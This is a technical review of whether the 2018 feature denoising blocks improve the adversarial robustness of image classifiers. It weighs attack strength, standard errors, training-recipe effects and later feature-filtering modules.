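With 1,000 images, the standard error is about 1.5 percentage points for a score near 39% and 0.8 points for one near 7%. If two scores are treated as though they came from separate sets of images, the standard error of their difference is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors.

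| Test | Gain from blocks (points) | Standard error of the gain (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Untargeted, 4/255 | −0.8 | 2.2 |
| Untargeted, 16/255 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| Random-targeted, 16/255 (lower success rate) | 2.0 | 2.2 |

None of these differences is close to about twice its standard error, the usual threshold for considering chance an unlikely explanation. At 4/255, the 95% range for the gain is −5.1 to 3.5 points, so the test does not rule out a benefit about as large as the one Xie and colleagues reported.

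Both networks faced the same 1,000 images, however, and a paired analysis would use that fact. Images that both networks get right, or both get wrong, say nothing about which is better. Let b be the number of images that only the network with blocks classifies correctly, and c the number that only the plain one does. The gain is (b − c)/n, and for small gains its standard error is about

√(b + c) / n

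At 16/255, the network with blocks kept 75 images and the plain one kept 63, a gain of 1.2 points. Qin and colleagues published only these totals, so the number of images that both networks kept is unknown. If both kept the same 51 images, the network with blocks kept 24 that the plain one lost, and the plain one kept 12 that the other lost. The standard error would then be 0.6 points, and the gain would be just about clear. If they shared only 30 images, those counts would be 45 and 33, the standard error would be 0.9 points, and the gain would remain doubtful.

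Pairing the results by image could not make the plain network a clear winner at 4/255. Its lead of eight images out of 1,000 would reach two standard errors only if the networks disagreed on at most 16 images, and two separately trained networks almost certainly disagree on more. Pairing could still narrow the range of plausible gains from denoising. If the networks disagreed on 150 images, for example, the range would be −3.2 to 1.6 points, which would exclude a gain as large as the original one.

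One might expect a smaller gain at 4/255 anyway. Guo and colleagues trained ordinary ResNets on ImageNet at this limit, using a form of adversarial training that needs less compute. Under PGD-100, a ResNet-152 scored 36.0%, 1.7 points higher than a ResNet-101 at 34.3%. In the original tests at 16/255, the same increase in depth had raised accuracy by about three points, slightly less than the blocks did. If the benefit of the blocks shrinks in proportion, it would be around two points at 4/255, and a test with a standard error of 2.2 points could easily fail to detect it.

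A larger test would have been feasible. Qin and colleagues cited computational constraints, and their attack takes up to 4,000 gradient steps per image, but running it on all 50,000 validation images would take only about 5% as much computation as training one of the networks against PGD-30 for 110 epochs. Testing about 19,000 images would reduce the standard error at 4/255 to half a percentage point, even without pairing the results by image.

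All of these calculations account only for uncertainty from the choice of test images. Including the variation between training runs would make the conclusions even less certain.

### The 2018 headline under an untargeted attack

Xie and colleagues reported that their network with denoising blocks kept 42.6% accuracy after 2,000 PGD steps. Under the untargeted attack of Qin and colleagues, the released network kept 7.5% accuracy on 1,000 images, so the earlier result does not mean that about four images in ten are safe from almost any attack within the limit. The attack fooled the released network on 593 of the 668 images it had originally classified correctly (89%), and the plain network on 578 of 641 (90%).

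Some of this drop comes from the optimizer. Zoran and colleagues attacked a denoising ResNet-152 using Adam with random targets and reduced its accuracy to 33.0% in 250 steps, compared with 44.2% for the usual PGD with the same number of steps. Most of the remaining drop, from 33.0% to 7.5%, presumably comes from letting the attacker choose the easiest wrong class, although the 20 starting points also helped. An attack of 200 steps toward an easy class was therefore much stronger than one of 2,000 steps toward a poorly chosen class.

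Xu, Tao and colleagues (2020) found a similar gap in *Towards Feature Space Adversarial Attack*, reporting that the denoising defense had 42.6% accuracy under targeted PGD and 12.5% under untargeted PGD. Clean accuracy also differed between the two tests (61.3% and 51.3%), so the test conditions probably differed in some other way too, and the comparison only roughly confirms the gap.

The 42.6% figure is still correct, but it measures only resistance to attacks with random targets. Neither ResNet-152 is secure at 16/255 by the ordinary standard, which counts any misclassification as a successful attack.

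Comparing two networks is also a poor test of the blocks when both misclassify more than 90% of images, because even a real improvement in the features might correct only a few of them. The 4/255 test is better in this respect because both networks still classify about 40% of images correctly.

### Fewer wrong classes within reach

Gowal and colleagues ran a stronger untargeted attack, MultiTargeted, on the same two released networks, and the blocks' small advantage disappeared. MultiTargeted corrects a weakness of ordinary untargeted PGD, which always pushes the input toward the wrong class that currently scores highest and may miss one that is easier to reach.

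A one-dimensional example illustrates why an ordinary attack can fail. Suppose an image consists of a single pixel and there are three classes. Darkening the pixel as far as the limit allows makes the classifier choose one wrong class. Brightening it raises the other wrong class's score, but never enough to overtake the correct one. An ordinary attack that starts on the bright side keeps brightening the pixel until it reaches the limit, where the classifier is still correct. With two random starts, the attack succeeds 75% of the time. MultiTargeted uses one start to attack each wrong class, so two starts always succeed.

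The weakness matters most when the attack can reach few wrong classes. Gowal and colleagues generated a million random linear classifiers with three classes and gave the ordinary attack two starts. It always succeeded when both wrong classes were reachable, but 92.4% of the time when only one was. They also proved that MultiTargeted always finds a successful attack on a linear classifier if one exists, provided it tries every wrong class. Adversarially trained deep networks tend to be close to linear within the perturbation limit.

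On ImageNet, trying all 999 wrong classes would take a great deal of compute, so MultiTargeted tries only those with the highest logits. Gowal and colleagues gave it 20 starts of 200 steps for each class and gave ordinary PGD the same total number of steps. At 16/255, the network with blocks was more accurate under ordinary PGD. Under MultiTargeted with two or more target classes, both networks scored lower and were "on par". Gowal and colleagues published the accuracies only as curves, so the size of any remaining difference is hard to judge. Still, the result suggests that the 1.2-point difference in Qin and colleagues' test was partly due to an attack that was less efficient against the blocks.

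Qin and colleagues did not run this attack on ImageNet because looping over all the classes could take several days even on 50 GPUs. On CIFAR-10, the attack lowered the accuracy of plain adversarial training by over five points more than their ordinary untargeted attack did. Their ImageNet accuracies of 39.7% and 38.9% at 4/255 are therefore probably too high, and a stronger attack could change which model ranks higher.

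Zoran and colleagues tested a network that looks at an image in several steps against a plain and a denoising ResNet-152, both trained against PGD-30 at 16/255. With random targets, they found a larger benefit from the denoising blocks than Xie and colleagues had.

| Random-targeted attack | Plain | With blocks | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-10 | 53.3% | 56.3% | 3.0 |
| PGD-100 | 39.6% | 45.8% | 6.3 |
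| PGD-1000 | 36.2% | 43.4% | 7.2 |
| PGD-1000, strongest of 100 starts | 35.8% | 41.4% | 5.6 |
| PGD-10,000 (2,200 images) | 36.8% | 43.0% | 6.2 |
| Adam, 250 steps | 26.4% | 33.0% | 6.6 |

The gain persisted with ten thousand attack steps, a hundred restarts and a different optimizer, so gradient masking is an unlikely explanation. Zoran and colleagues also tried an attack that estimates gradients from the network's outputs alone. It was much weaker than PGD against both networks, as expected if the true gradients are reliable.

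The size of the gain is less trustworthy. The denoising network scored within a point of the results Xie and colleagues published for PGD-100 and for their longest attack, but the plain network scored two to three points below theirs. Zoran and colleagues did not say whether they trained the plain network themselves or downloaded it. If they trained it with slightly different settings, a weaker baseline could account for about half of the apparent gain. If they used the same settings, the shortfall means that two runs of plain adversarial training can differ by almost as much as the blocks were supposed to add. Their paper also includes untargeted results for both networks, but these match those of Qin and colleagues to the last digit, so they don't count as a second measurement.

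The targeted and untargeted results are compatible. Because the random-targeted attack draws its class evenly from the 999 wrong ones, its success rate estimates the average share of wrong classes that the attack can reach. At 16/255, Qin and colleagues measured rates of 40% for the plain network and 38% for the one with blocks, or about 400 and 380 classes per image. The PGD-1000 results of Zoran and colleagues correspond to about 410 and 325. Having 20 or even 85 fewer reachable classes makes a network do better against random targets. But an untargeted attack succeeds if it reaches any wrong class, and with more than 300 reachable on average, nearly every image has at least one.

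Gowal and colleagues offered much the same explanation and added that their result does not necessarily contradict Xie and colleagues' result. The blocks may make many unlikely mistakes harder to cause while leaving the most likely ones about as easy to cause as before.

### The blocks in smaller networks

Guo and colleagues reported that adding denoising blocks improved both clean and robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. They mainly studied network architecture. They adversarially trained one large network that contained many smaller ones, sampled 1,000 of these, and briefly trained each one further. Densely connected designs tended to be more robust, which led to a family of networks they called RobNet. To see whether RobNet could be combined with other defenses, they added denoising blocks to RobNet-large and to an ordinary ResNet-18. They trained every network against PGD-7 at 8/255.

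| Network | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD-100 |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 78.38% | 45.10% |
| ResNet-18 with blocks | 78.75% | 45.82% |
| RobNet-large | 78.57% | 49.24% |
| RobNet-large with blocks | 84.03% | 49.97% |
| RobNet-large, enlarged, no blocks | 85.69% | 50.26% |

The blocks added 0.72 points of robust accuracy to the ResNet-18 and 0.73 points to RobNet-large. On the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, the standard error of such a difference is about 0.7 points if the two models' results are treated as independent, so neither gain by itself is clearly distinguishable from chance. The two networks improved by nearly the same amount, which is mildly encouraging. RobNet-large's clean accuracy rose by 5.5 points, which is about ten times the standard error and can't be due to the choice of test images.

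Guo and colleagues concluded that the two techniques complement each other and that RobNet makes better use of the blocks than ResNet-18 does. But the last row of the table suggests that RobNet-large may have been too small, in which case almost any added capacity would have helped. In a separate experiment, they enlarged it from 6.9 million to 33.4 million weights without adding any blocks. Clean accuracy rose by 7.1 points and robust accuracy by 1.0, much the same pattern as with the blocks. The blocks might still be an efficient way to add capacity, since they achieved about three quarters of both gains, but Guo and colleagues did not report how many weights the blocks added. Training a version with null blocks on CIFAR-10 would have taken little compute and would have shown whether the gains came from denoising or from added capacity.

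### Benchmarks and AutoAttack

The released denoising network, a ResNet-152, was also the most robust of eight ImageNet classifiers that Dong and colleagues tested with untargeted white-box attacks, using 1,000 validation images and 20 steps for the iterative attacks. The other seven were an undefended Inception v3, one trained against single-step attacks, a network with logit pairing, and four defenses that compress, coarsen or randomize the input. The benchmark did not include a plain ResNet-152 trained against PGD, so the ranking reflects the whole system and does not isolate the blocks' contribution. Dong and colleagues took the result as evidence for PGD-based adversarial training. Against attacks that repeatedly query the network instead of using its gradients, the two randomized defenses usually did better than the denoising network.

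Later benchmarks use better attacks. In a large study cited by *RobustBench* (2020), AutoAttack lowered almost all the robust accuracies that researchers had reported for their own defenses. *RobustART* (2021) applies AutoAttack to many ImageNet architectures under aligned training settings, which is close to the design needed to test the blocks.

No one appears to have published an AutoAttack comparison of ImageNet networks with and without the 2018 blocks, or any other matched ImageNet test of the blocks since 2019. Xie and colleagues released both ResNet-152s, so someone could run AutoAttack on them at several perturbation limits without training anything. This would show whether these two networks differ under a strong untargeted attack. Attributing a difference to the filters would also require a network with null blocks and several training runs of each kind of network.

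## Other changes that raise robustness by as much

Changes to training without a filter have raised robust accuracy as much as the denoising blocks did, sometimes with no extra computation. The blocks added 3.4 points to a ResNet-152 under PGD-2000. Xie and Yuille used the same code, baseline and attack, changed how batch normalization works in the last 10 of 110 training epochs, and gained 3.0 points. In other setups, smoother activation functions, a penalty on curved loss surfaces and a different weight decay have each added more than five points.

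### Batch normalization

When a network is trained on clean images, the mini-batch statistics that batch normalization uses in training come to match the stored averages it uses at test time. Xie and Yuille compared the two in 20 randomly sampled channels of an adversarially trained ResNet-152 and found that the means matched but the variances differed in some channels.

Suppose a channel has a mean of 2 and the layer receives the value 6. During training, the mini-batch variance is 4, so the layer divides the difference by 2 and returns 2. At test time, the layer uses a stored variance of 6.25, so it divides by 2.5 and returns 1.6, although the later layers were trained on 2.

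To fix this, Xie and Yuille also used the stored averages during the last 10 epochs of training, so the weights could adapt to them. The table shows the results at 16/255 with random targets, next to those of the original denoising network.

| Network | Clean | PGD-10 | PGD-100 | PGD-2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 62.3% | 52.5% | 41.7% | 39.2% |
| ResNet-152, normalization fixed | 62.1% | 52.4% | 43.9% | 42.2% |
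| The same, with mini-batches of 2,048 images | 62.7% | 53.3% | 45.0% | 43.3% |
| ResNet-338, normalization fixed | 65.4% | 55.5% | 46.6% | 44.6% |
| ResNet-638, normalization fixed | 67.2% | 57.2% | 48.7% | 46.7% |
| ResNet-152 with denoising blocks | 65.3% | 55.7% | 45.5% | 42.6% |

The normalization fix made no difference on clean images or under PGD-10, but it helped more as the attack got longer. The denoising blocks added about three points in every test, including on clean images. Under PGD-2000, the network with the normalization fix lost 19.9 points of accuracy, while the baseline and the denoising network each lost about 23, so by this measure the fix limited the damage more than the blocks did.

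The evidence for the fix is also broader. Xie and Yuille tested it with three training methods and four lengths of training attack, and accuracy under PGD-2000 rose by 1.3 to 3.3 percentage points in all 12 combinations.

Halving the mini-batch from 4,096 to 2,048 images added another 1.1 points, which put the plain ResNet-152 slightly ahead of the denoising network under PGD-2000, though it stayed behind on clean images and under the shorter attacks. The comparison favors the plain network, because Xie and Yuille picked the best of five batch sizes for it and nobody tuned the denoising network in the same way. Still, it shows that ordinary changes to the training recipe can produce a gain of 3.4 points. Strengthening the training attack from PGD-5 to PGD-30 had a similar effect, raising the plain network's robust accuracy from 35.9% to 39.2%, but it took about five times as much compute.

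Normalization matters far more when the training set also includes clean images. Clean and attacked images produce different means and variances, but an ordinary batch normalization layer uses one estimate for both. A ResNet-152 trained on equal numbers of each was 20.9% accurate under PGD-2000. Using separate normalization layers for the two kinds of image raised this to 38.3%. Group normalization, which computes its statistics within each image, raised it to 39.0%. Clean accuracy with group normalization was 67.5%, 5.2 points higher than the plain baseline's, with almost the same robustness.

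The network that scored 20.9% scored 56.2% under PGD-10, higher than the denoising network's 55.7%, so a ten-step test would not have shown the problem.

### Depth

With the normalization fixed, going from ResNet-152 to ResNet-338 added 2.4 points of accuracy under PGD-2000. With training on clean images only, the same increase in depth added just 0.5 points of clean accuracy. Xie and Yuille concluded that networks need to be deeper for attacked images than for clean ones.

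The ResNet-338 also allows a rough comparison between networks of equal clean accuracy with and without the blocks, which the original experiments lacked. It has almost the same accuracy as the denoising ResNet-152 on clean images and under PGD-10, and scores 2.0 points higher under PGD-2000. But it also has the normalization fix. If the fix added 3.0 points here too, a ResNet-338 without it would have scored about 41.6% under PGD-2000, one point below the denoising network. The blocks may therefore improve robustness slightly beyond the effect of higher clean accuracy, though this estimate depends on single training runs and an untested assumption about the size of the fix's effect.

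Four Gaussian denoising blocks need about 6 billion multiplications per image, compared with about 13.5 billion for the 62 extra residual blocks in a ResNet-338.

Xie and Yuille's paper includes no network with denoising blocks, so it is unknown whether the gains from the blocks and the normalization fix add up. One more training run would have shown this. They might add up, since the fix helps mainly against long attacks and the blocks help against short and long ones alike. If they added perfectly, a ResNet-152 with both would score 45.6% under PGD-2000. However, each block contains a batch normalization layer, so part of the blocks' gain could depend on how normalization worked in the original recipe.

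### Smooth activation functions

The slope of ReLU, the standard activation function, jumps from 0 to 1 at an input of zero. Xie, Tan and colleagues (2020), in *Smooth Adversarial Training*, argued that this jump is especially harmful in adversarial training, which needs gradients both to attack the images and to update the weights. One of their replacements was the parametric softplus:

f(x) = (1/α) log(1 + exp(αx))

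Its slope is 1 / (1 + exp(−αx)). With α = 10, moving the input from −0.01 to 0.01 changes the slope from 0.475 to 0.525.

The first test of the explanation kept ReLU in the network and replaced its slope with a smooth one only when computing gradients. ResNet-50s were trained against one-step attacks at 4/255 and tested with PGD-200. Using smooth gradients only for the training attack raised robust accuracy from 33.0% to 34.5%. Using them only for the weight updates raised it to 35.8%, and using them for both raised it to 36.9%. Replacing ReLU completely with the parametric softplus gave 38.7%.

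The best function was SiLU, which multiplies x by 1 / (1 + exp(−x)). It raised robust accuracy by 9.3 points to 42.3%, and clean accuracy from 68.8% to 69.7%. Smoothness can't explain the whole gain, since SiLU and the parametric softplus are both smooth but differ by 3.6 points.

On a ResNet-152, the network Xie and colleagues had used to test the denoising blocks, SiLU raised robust accuracy from 39.4% to 46.0%. This 6.6-point gain is nearly twice that of the blocks, but it was measured with a smaller perturbation limit and a much weaker training attack. Better gradients might help less when the training attack is already strong. However, Xie, Tan and colleagues found that a second attack step in training improved the ReLU network by only 0.6 points.

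An activation function that improves robustness on ImageNet doesn't reliably do so on other datasets. On CIFAR-10, softplus raised a ResNet-18's accuracy under AutoAttack by 2.3 points, but SiLU lowered it.

### Local linearity regularization

Qin and colleagues changed the training loss instead of the network. When an attacker changes an image x by δ, the gradient predicts how much the loss L will rise. The error of that prediction is

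g(δ) = |L(x + δ) − L(x) − δ · ∇L(x)|

If the loss is 0.5 on the clean image, the gradient predicts a rise of 0.3, and the loss actually reaches 2.0, then g is 1.2. A large g means the loss surface curves sharply, so an attack with few steps can miss images that fool the network.

The method searches within the perturbation limit for the δ with the largest error, then trains the network to minimize

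L(x) + λ g(δ) + μ |δ · ∇L(x)|

where λ and μ set the strength of the two penalties. The first penalty keeps the surface close to linear and the second keeps it from being steep. Together the two quantities limit the damage: no change within the limit can raise the loss by more than the largest prediction error plus the rise that the gradient predicts for that change.

A few steps are enough to find a damaging change on a nearly linear loss surface, so at 4/255 Qin and colleagues used two steps per update instead of the 30 in their plain adversarial training. This cut training time from 36 hours to 7. Their ResNet-152 kept 47.0% accuracy under their untargeted attack, compared with 39.7% for plain adversarial training and 38.9% with denoising blocks. The 7.3-point lead over the plain network is more than three times its standard error on the 1,000 test images. Clean accuracy was also the highest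 of the three, at 72.7%.

The random-targeted attack would have missed this improvement. Its success rate was 0.4%, practically the same as for the other two networks.

At 16/255, the method's robust accuracy was 6.1%, slightly below that of both released networks, and its clean accuracy fell to 51.2%, about 13 points below the plain network's. Its advantage at 4/255 therefore doesn't extend to the limit at which the blocks originally succeeded.

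### Sensitivity to training settings

Some large gains come from settings that researchers rarely discuss, such as weight decay, which pulls every weight slightly toward zero at each update. *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* (Pang, Yang and colleagues, 2020) listed 21 adversarial training methods for CIFAR-10 and found three different weight decay values in use, from 0.0001 to 0.0005.

Training the same wide residual network with the highest weight decay instead of the lowest raised accuracy under PGD-10 from 49.5% to 56.6%, and under AutoAttack from 46.4% to 52.2%. Clean accuracy changed by only 0.2 points, so measuring it alone would have missed the difference in robustness. For TRADES, the training method that Dong and colleagues had compared with plain adversarial training, raising weight decay from 0.0002 to 0.0005 added 2.0 to 3.8 points under AutoAttack.

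Xie and colleagues trained the networks with and without denoising blocks in the same way, so different weight decay cannot explain the gain they originally reported. Training differences are more likely to distort a comparison that takes its baseline from another paper. Even a shared recipe can suit one network better than another, and only tuning both would rule that out.

Gains from separate improvements often overlap. After Pang and colleagues corrected the weight decay, switching the same network from ReLU to softplus added 0.5 points under AutoAttack, and label smoothing added another 0.3. The blocks may therefore add less than their 3.4 points to a network trained with a better recipe.

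ImageNet training may be less sensitive to these settings. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, Singh, Croce and Hein (2023) varied weight decay and label smoothing around their default values and saw no effect on robustness, although other choices in their recipe had a large effect.

### How robust ImageNet classifiers are built now

Most of the strongest ImageNet defenses now use ConvNeXts or transformers instead of ResNets. A ConvNeXt is a modernized ResNet that still uses convolutions. A vision transformer, or ViT, splits the image into patches and uses self-attention to mix information between them.

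Singh and colleagues improved the training of small versions of both in stages. They also included an isotropic ConvNeXt, which has a ViT's layout but uses convolutions instead of attention. The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255 on 5,000 images, and each row adds to the one above.

| Training | ConvNeXt-T | ViT-S | Isotropic ConvNeXt-S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random initial weights, light augmentation, 50 epochs | 37.1% | 31.8% | 31.7% |
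| Initial weights from a network trained on clean images | 41.6% | 39.1% | 38.9% |
| Heavy augmentation | 46.5% | 39.2% | 38.5% |
| 300 epochs instead of 50 | 48.6% | 44.0% | 44.2% |
| Convolutional stem | 49.5% | 48.1% | 45.9% |

Heavy augmentation means strongly altering the training images, for example by blending two photographs or pasting part of one into another. The convolutional stem shrinks the image gradually with a few small convolutions, which replace the network's first step of cutting the image into separate patches.

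Together, these changes added 12.4 points to the ConvNeXt and 16.3 to the ViT. Several steps added more than the denoising blocks did in 2018, although the perturbation limits and attacks differ. The order of the changes also matters, since training failed when Singh and colleagues tried heavy augmentation on a ConvNeXt with random initial weights. *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (2022) had recommended light augmentation and reached 47.6% with a large transformer.

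A change can also help one network much more than another. The modified training procedure in *When Adversarial Training Meets Vision Transformers* (2022) raised a ViT-B's accuracy under AutoAttack from 28.8% to 34.6%, but raised that of a Swin-B, another kind of transformer, only from 37.9% to 38.6%. The blocks' gain in a ResNet-152 is therefore weak evidence of how much they would help a current network. Gains of this size remain common. For example, *S2O* (2026), a training method based on the statistics of a network's weights, added 2.2 and 3.4 points to two transformers on Imagenette, a small subset of ImageNet.

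The highest scores come from much larger networks and training sets. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) trained a ViT with a billion weights on more than a billion images from the web. To reduce computation, they did most of the training on shrunken images with weak attacks, then trained briefly at full resolution with stronger attacks. Web images lack ImageNet labels, so the network learned to match each image to its caption. It reached 71.0% accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255, and the released model has a clean accuracy of 83.9%.

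Cihang Xie, the first author of the denoising paper, is one of the authors, but the network is a standard ViT with no denoising blocks. *Scaling and Taming Adversarial Training with Synthetic Data* (ICCV 2025) reports 71.54%, which appears to be the highest published score. It attributes the result to synthetic images, larger models and measures against overfitting.

The RobustBench leaderboard doesn't include either result. In July 2026, *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) counted 30 ImageNet models on it, none newer than 2024. The top model was a large Swin transformer with 62.1% robust and 78.8% clean accuracy. It has a feature filter, MeanSparse, but this filter is added after training and works differently from the 2018 blocks.

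### Attention as a non-local filter

Self-attention closely resembles the Gaussian filter, so every ViT has something like that filter in each layer. If non-local averaging gave strong protection, ViTs should be clearly more robust than convolutional networks of similar size and training.

The closest test is between the ViT-S and the isotropic ConvNeXt-S of Singh and colleagues. The two models are similar in size, and both divide the image into the same patches and pass them through a stack of identical blocks. The ViT mixes positions by attention, whereas the ConvNeXt filters each channel over a limited neighborhood. Without the convolutional stem, their accuracies differed by at most 0.7 points at every stage of the recipe, and the full recipe gave 44.0% for the ViT and 44.2% for the ConvNeXt.

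With the stem, the ViT led by 2.2 points, about twice the standard error. Its clean accuracy was also 2.3 points higher, the same pattern as with the denoising blocks. An earlier ImageNet study that Singh and colleagues cite also found ViTs about as robust as ResNets of similar size and training.

Comparisons between networks of different sizes can mislead. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, a ConvNeXt-L scored 60.1% under AutoAttack and a ViT-B/16 scored 49.7% after similar 300-epoch training, but the ConvNeXt-L has more than twice as many weights. Its score still shows that a network can be highly robust without non-local averaging.

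This evidence about denoising blocks is indirect. A ViT uses attention in place of convolutions, whereas a denoising block is added to a ResNet that keeps its convolutions. The convolutions in the isotropic ConvNeXt can also learn to filter features by smoothing each channel over nearby positions. A trained ViT may not use attention to suppress noise, because its attention layers learn their own weights and transform the features before averaging them. A ViT that does no better than a ConvNeXt is therefore evidence against a large, automatic benefit from non-local averaging, but adding a few denoising blocks could still improve a convolutional network.

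## Later modules that filter feature maps

Since 2019, researchers have proposed many other modules that filter features inside adversarially trained networks. Most act on whole channels, frequencies or selected activations instead of averaging similar positions. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation*, Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained seven such modules on small images with the same recipe. When added to a ResNet-18 with plain adversarial training, the modules changed accuracy under AutoAttack by between −1.2 and +3.1 points. Gains under PGD were often much larger, which suggests that some of the modules partly mask gradients.

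Unless stated otherwise, the results below are for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Of the modules explained in detail, only MeanSparse has robustness results on ImageNet.

### How selecting features can mask gradients

A module that selects features, unlike one that averages them, can change its output abruptly when its input changes slightly. K-winners-take-all, a defense from 2020, keeps the k largest activations in a layer and sets the rest to zero. If a layer has activations of 5, 4 and 3.9 and keeps two of them, its output is (5, 4, 0). The third activation doesn't affect the output, so its gradient is zero. Yet raising it to 4.01 would change the output to (5, 0, 4.01), a jump that isn't reflected in the gradient PGD uses.

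Bai, Zeng and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Channel-wise Activation Suppressing*, showed that PGD-20 can overstate the robustness of k-winners-take-all. The method scored 50.7% under PGD-20, compared with 46.5% for plain adversarial training. It scored 16.7% under an attack that averages its gradient estimates over many nearby points to smooth out jumps in the network's output.

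Random selection causes a related problem, because the attacker computes a gradient for one random draw and the network then classifies the image with another. Stochastic activation pruning randomly keeps some activations, favoring large ones. Accuracy with this method was 46.4% under PGD-20 but 20.0% when the attack averaged gradients over many draws.

### Damping whole channels

Bai and colleagues proposed channel-wise activation suppressing (CAS), a module that targets channels that are too active as a whole, which a spatial filter can't correct. They found that attacked images activate channels more evenly than clean ones do, including channels that clean images of the same class rarely activate. Adversarial training reduced this difference but did not remove it. They saw the same pattern on ImageNet when they attacked 5,900 dog pictures at 16/255, using an adversarially trained ResNet-152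 released by Xie and colleagues. But they considered adversarial training on ImageNet too slow and never tested CAS there.

CAS averages each channel over all positions. A small linear classifier then predicts the image's class from these averages, using one weight per channel for each class. CAS multiplies every channel by its weight for the predicted class, or for the true class during training. If a channel's weight for "cat" is 0.1 and the small classifier predicts "cat", CAS reduces that channel's activity to a tenth. The small classifier and the rest of the network are trained together.

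CAS raised accuracy under PGD-20 from 46.5% to 48.9%. Under AutoAttack, it raised accuracy from 41.9% to 44.7% at the end of training, but only from 46.6% to 47.4% at the best point during training. Under an attack that queries the network without using gradients, accuracy was 83.3% with CAS and 45.1% without. This attack missed most of the adversarial examples for the CAS network, since white-box PGD reduced the same network's accuracy to 48.9%. Bai and colleagues nevertheless counted the query-attack result as a strength.

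The choice of the predicted class is itself an abrupt switch. In *CIFS*, Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2021) put CAS modules in two places and attacked them in several ways. When PGD-20 targeted only the network's final output, accuracy rose from 86.7% on clean images to 88.5%, a clear sign of misleading gradients. When it targeted the first CAS module instead, accuracy fell to 45.3%, below the 46.6% for the same network without CAS. Bai and colleagues had also attacked their module directly and still found a gain of 1.5 points, so the number of modules or the training settings may matter.

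CIFS, the alternative that Yan and colleagues proposed, also multiplies channels by weights, but it computes them from a small probe network's preliminary prediction. It takes the two highest-scoring classes and measures each channel's relevance by how much a small increase in that channel would raise their combined logits. A softmax then turns the relevances into multipliers. For relevances of 2, 0 and −1, the multipliers are 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04, so the least relevant channel almost disappears.

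Using two classes protects against probe errors. In the plain network under PGD-20, the true class came first for 46.6% of images but was among the top two for 71.7%.

Yan and colleagues let the attacker choose among several mixtures of the probes' losses and the final loss, and reported the most damaging one. Of the attacks adapted to a module in this group of papers, this is the most thorough. CIFS raised accuracy under PGD-20 from 46.6% to 51.2%. Under two of AutoAttack's four attacks, it raised accuracy from 44.0% to 46.2%. That second comparison used only 2,000 images, so the standard error of the difference is about 1.6 points.

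Much of the gain from CIFS seems to come from reducing the overfitting that often occurs late in adversarial training, when robust accuracy on test images falls. Stopping training early would have done about as well. When Yan and colleagues compared each network at its best point in training, accuracy under PGD-100 was 49.5% without CIFS and 49.8% with it. In a larger network, a WideResNet-28-10, it was 54.2% without CIFS and 52.0% with it.

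### Repairing features instead of deleting them

Damping a channel also discards any useful information in it. Kim, Cho and colleagues (2023) argued in *Feature Separation and Recalibration for Adversarial Robustness* that the activations responsible for mistakes still contain clues to the correct class. Their module, FSR, splits a feature map into robust and non-robust parts, adjusts the non-robust part to recover those clues, and recombines the two.

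FSR makes the split with Gumbel-softmax, a smooth substitute for a yes-or-no decision. Gumbel-softmax adds random noise to an activation's score and converts the result into a number between 0 and 1, usually close to one end. Unlike a hard threshold, it has a usable gradient.

Kim and colleagues report improvements of up to 8.57% in their abstract, but the gains were much smaller on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. When they combined several attacks, FSR raised accuracy from 22.5% to 23.0%. This gain is smaller than the standard error of the difference on 10,000 test images. Clean accuracy fell by one point. With TRADES instead of plain adversarial training, FSR raised robust accuracy by about one point but lowered clean accuracy by 4.6 points.

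### Filtering frequencies

The frequency preference control module (FPCM) is the closest of these modules to the original smoothing filters. Bu, Huang and Cui (2023), in *Towards Building More Robust Models with Frequency Bias*, started from evidence that adversarially trained networks rely mainly on low frequencies, the broad patterns in an image. They placed FPCM near the ends of a network's stages, where fine-grained activity was strongest. Xie and colleagues had also put their four blocks at the ends of stages.

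FPCM uses a Fourier transform to split each channel x into patterns of different frequencies. It shrinks the high frequencies and transforms the result back into a smoothed map x̂. The output is

α x̂ + (1 − α)(x − x̂)

where x − x̂ is the fine detail that the smoothing removed. The module computes α for each channel from the input and keeps it between 0.5 and 1. At α = 0.5, the output is just x/2, with no smoothing. At α = 0.75, detail gets a third of the weight of the smoothed map, and at α = 1 it disappears.

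Multiplying frequencies by fixed factors is equivalent to averaging over positions with fixed weights, so FPCM's filter is a wider, softer version of the 2018 mean filter. Both filters are linear and let gradients through.

Over five runs, FPCM raised average accuracy under AutoAttack from 47.4% to 49.3% and under PGD-50 by 2.5 points. Clean accuracy fell from 85.1% to 82.9%. This trade-off is what one would expect from a filter that removes both useful detail and some of the attack, but the 2018 blocks had raised both clean and robust accuracy. In a larger network, a WideResNet-34-10, FPCM instead raised clean accuracy by 0.7 points and accuracy under AutoAttack by 0.4.

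*Mitigating Low-Frequency Bias* (2024) argues that suppressing high frequencies discards useful features. Kim and colleagues had made a similar argument about deleting activations. The paper's module passes the high-frequency part of the feature map through a small three-layer convolutional network and adds the result to the unchanged low-frequency part.

### Removing small deviations after training

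MeanSparse, introduced in 2024, filters activations in networks that have already been adversarially trained. It uses the mean and standard deviation of each channel's activations. Activations within a chosen distance of the mean are set to the mean, and the rest are unchanged. With a mean of 2 and a distance of 0.3, activations of 1.8 and 2.2 both become 2, while 2.5 stays at 2.5. This prevents an attacker from using small changes within the band, and it removes little information if the band is narrow.

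MeanSparse raised a large Swin transformer's accuracy under AutoAttack on ImageNet at 4/255 from 59.6% to 62.1%, with almost no loss of clean accuracy. The networks with and without MeanSparse share the same trained weights, so neither differences between training runs nor added capacity can explain the gain.

Gradient masking is still a concern because the filter is flat inside the band and jumps at its edges. One of AutoAttack's four attacks, Square, doesn't use gradients, but it is usually weaker than the other three. A more direct test would replace the filter with a smooth approximation when computing gradients, as Athalye and colleagues did with pixel filters.

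### Randomizing feature statistics

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Feature Statistics with Uncertainty Help Adversarial Robustness*, instead added noise to the features. They found that attacks make images more alike in each channel's mean and standard deviation over positions. Their module, FSU, randomly changes these statistics to spread the images out again.

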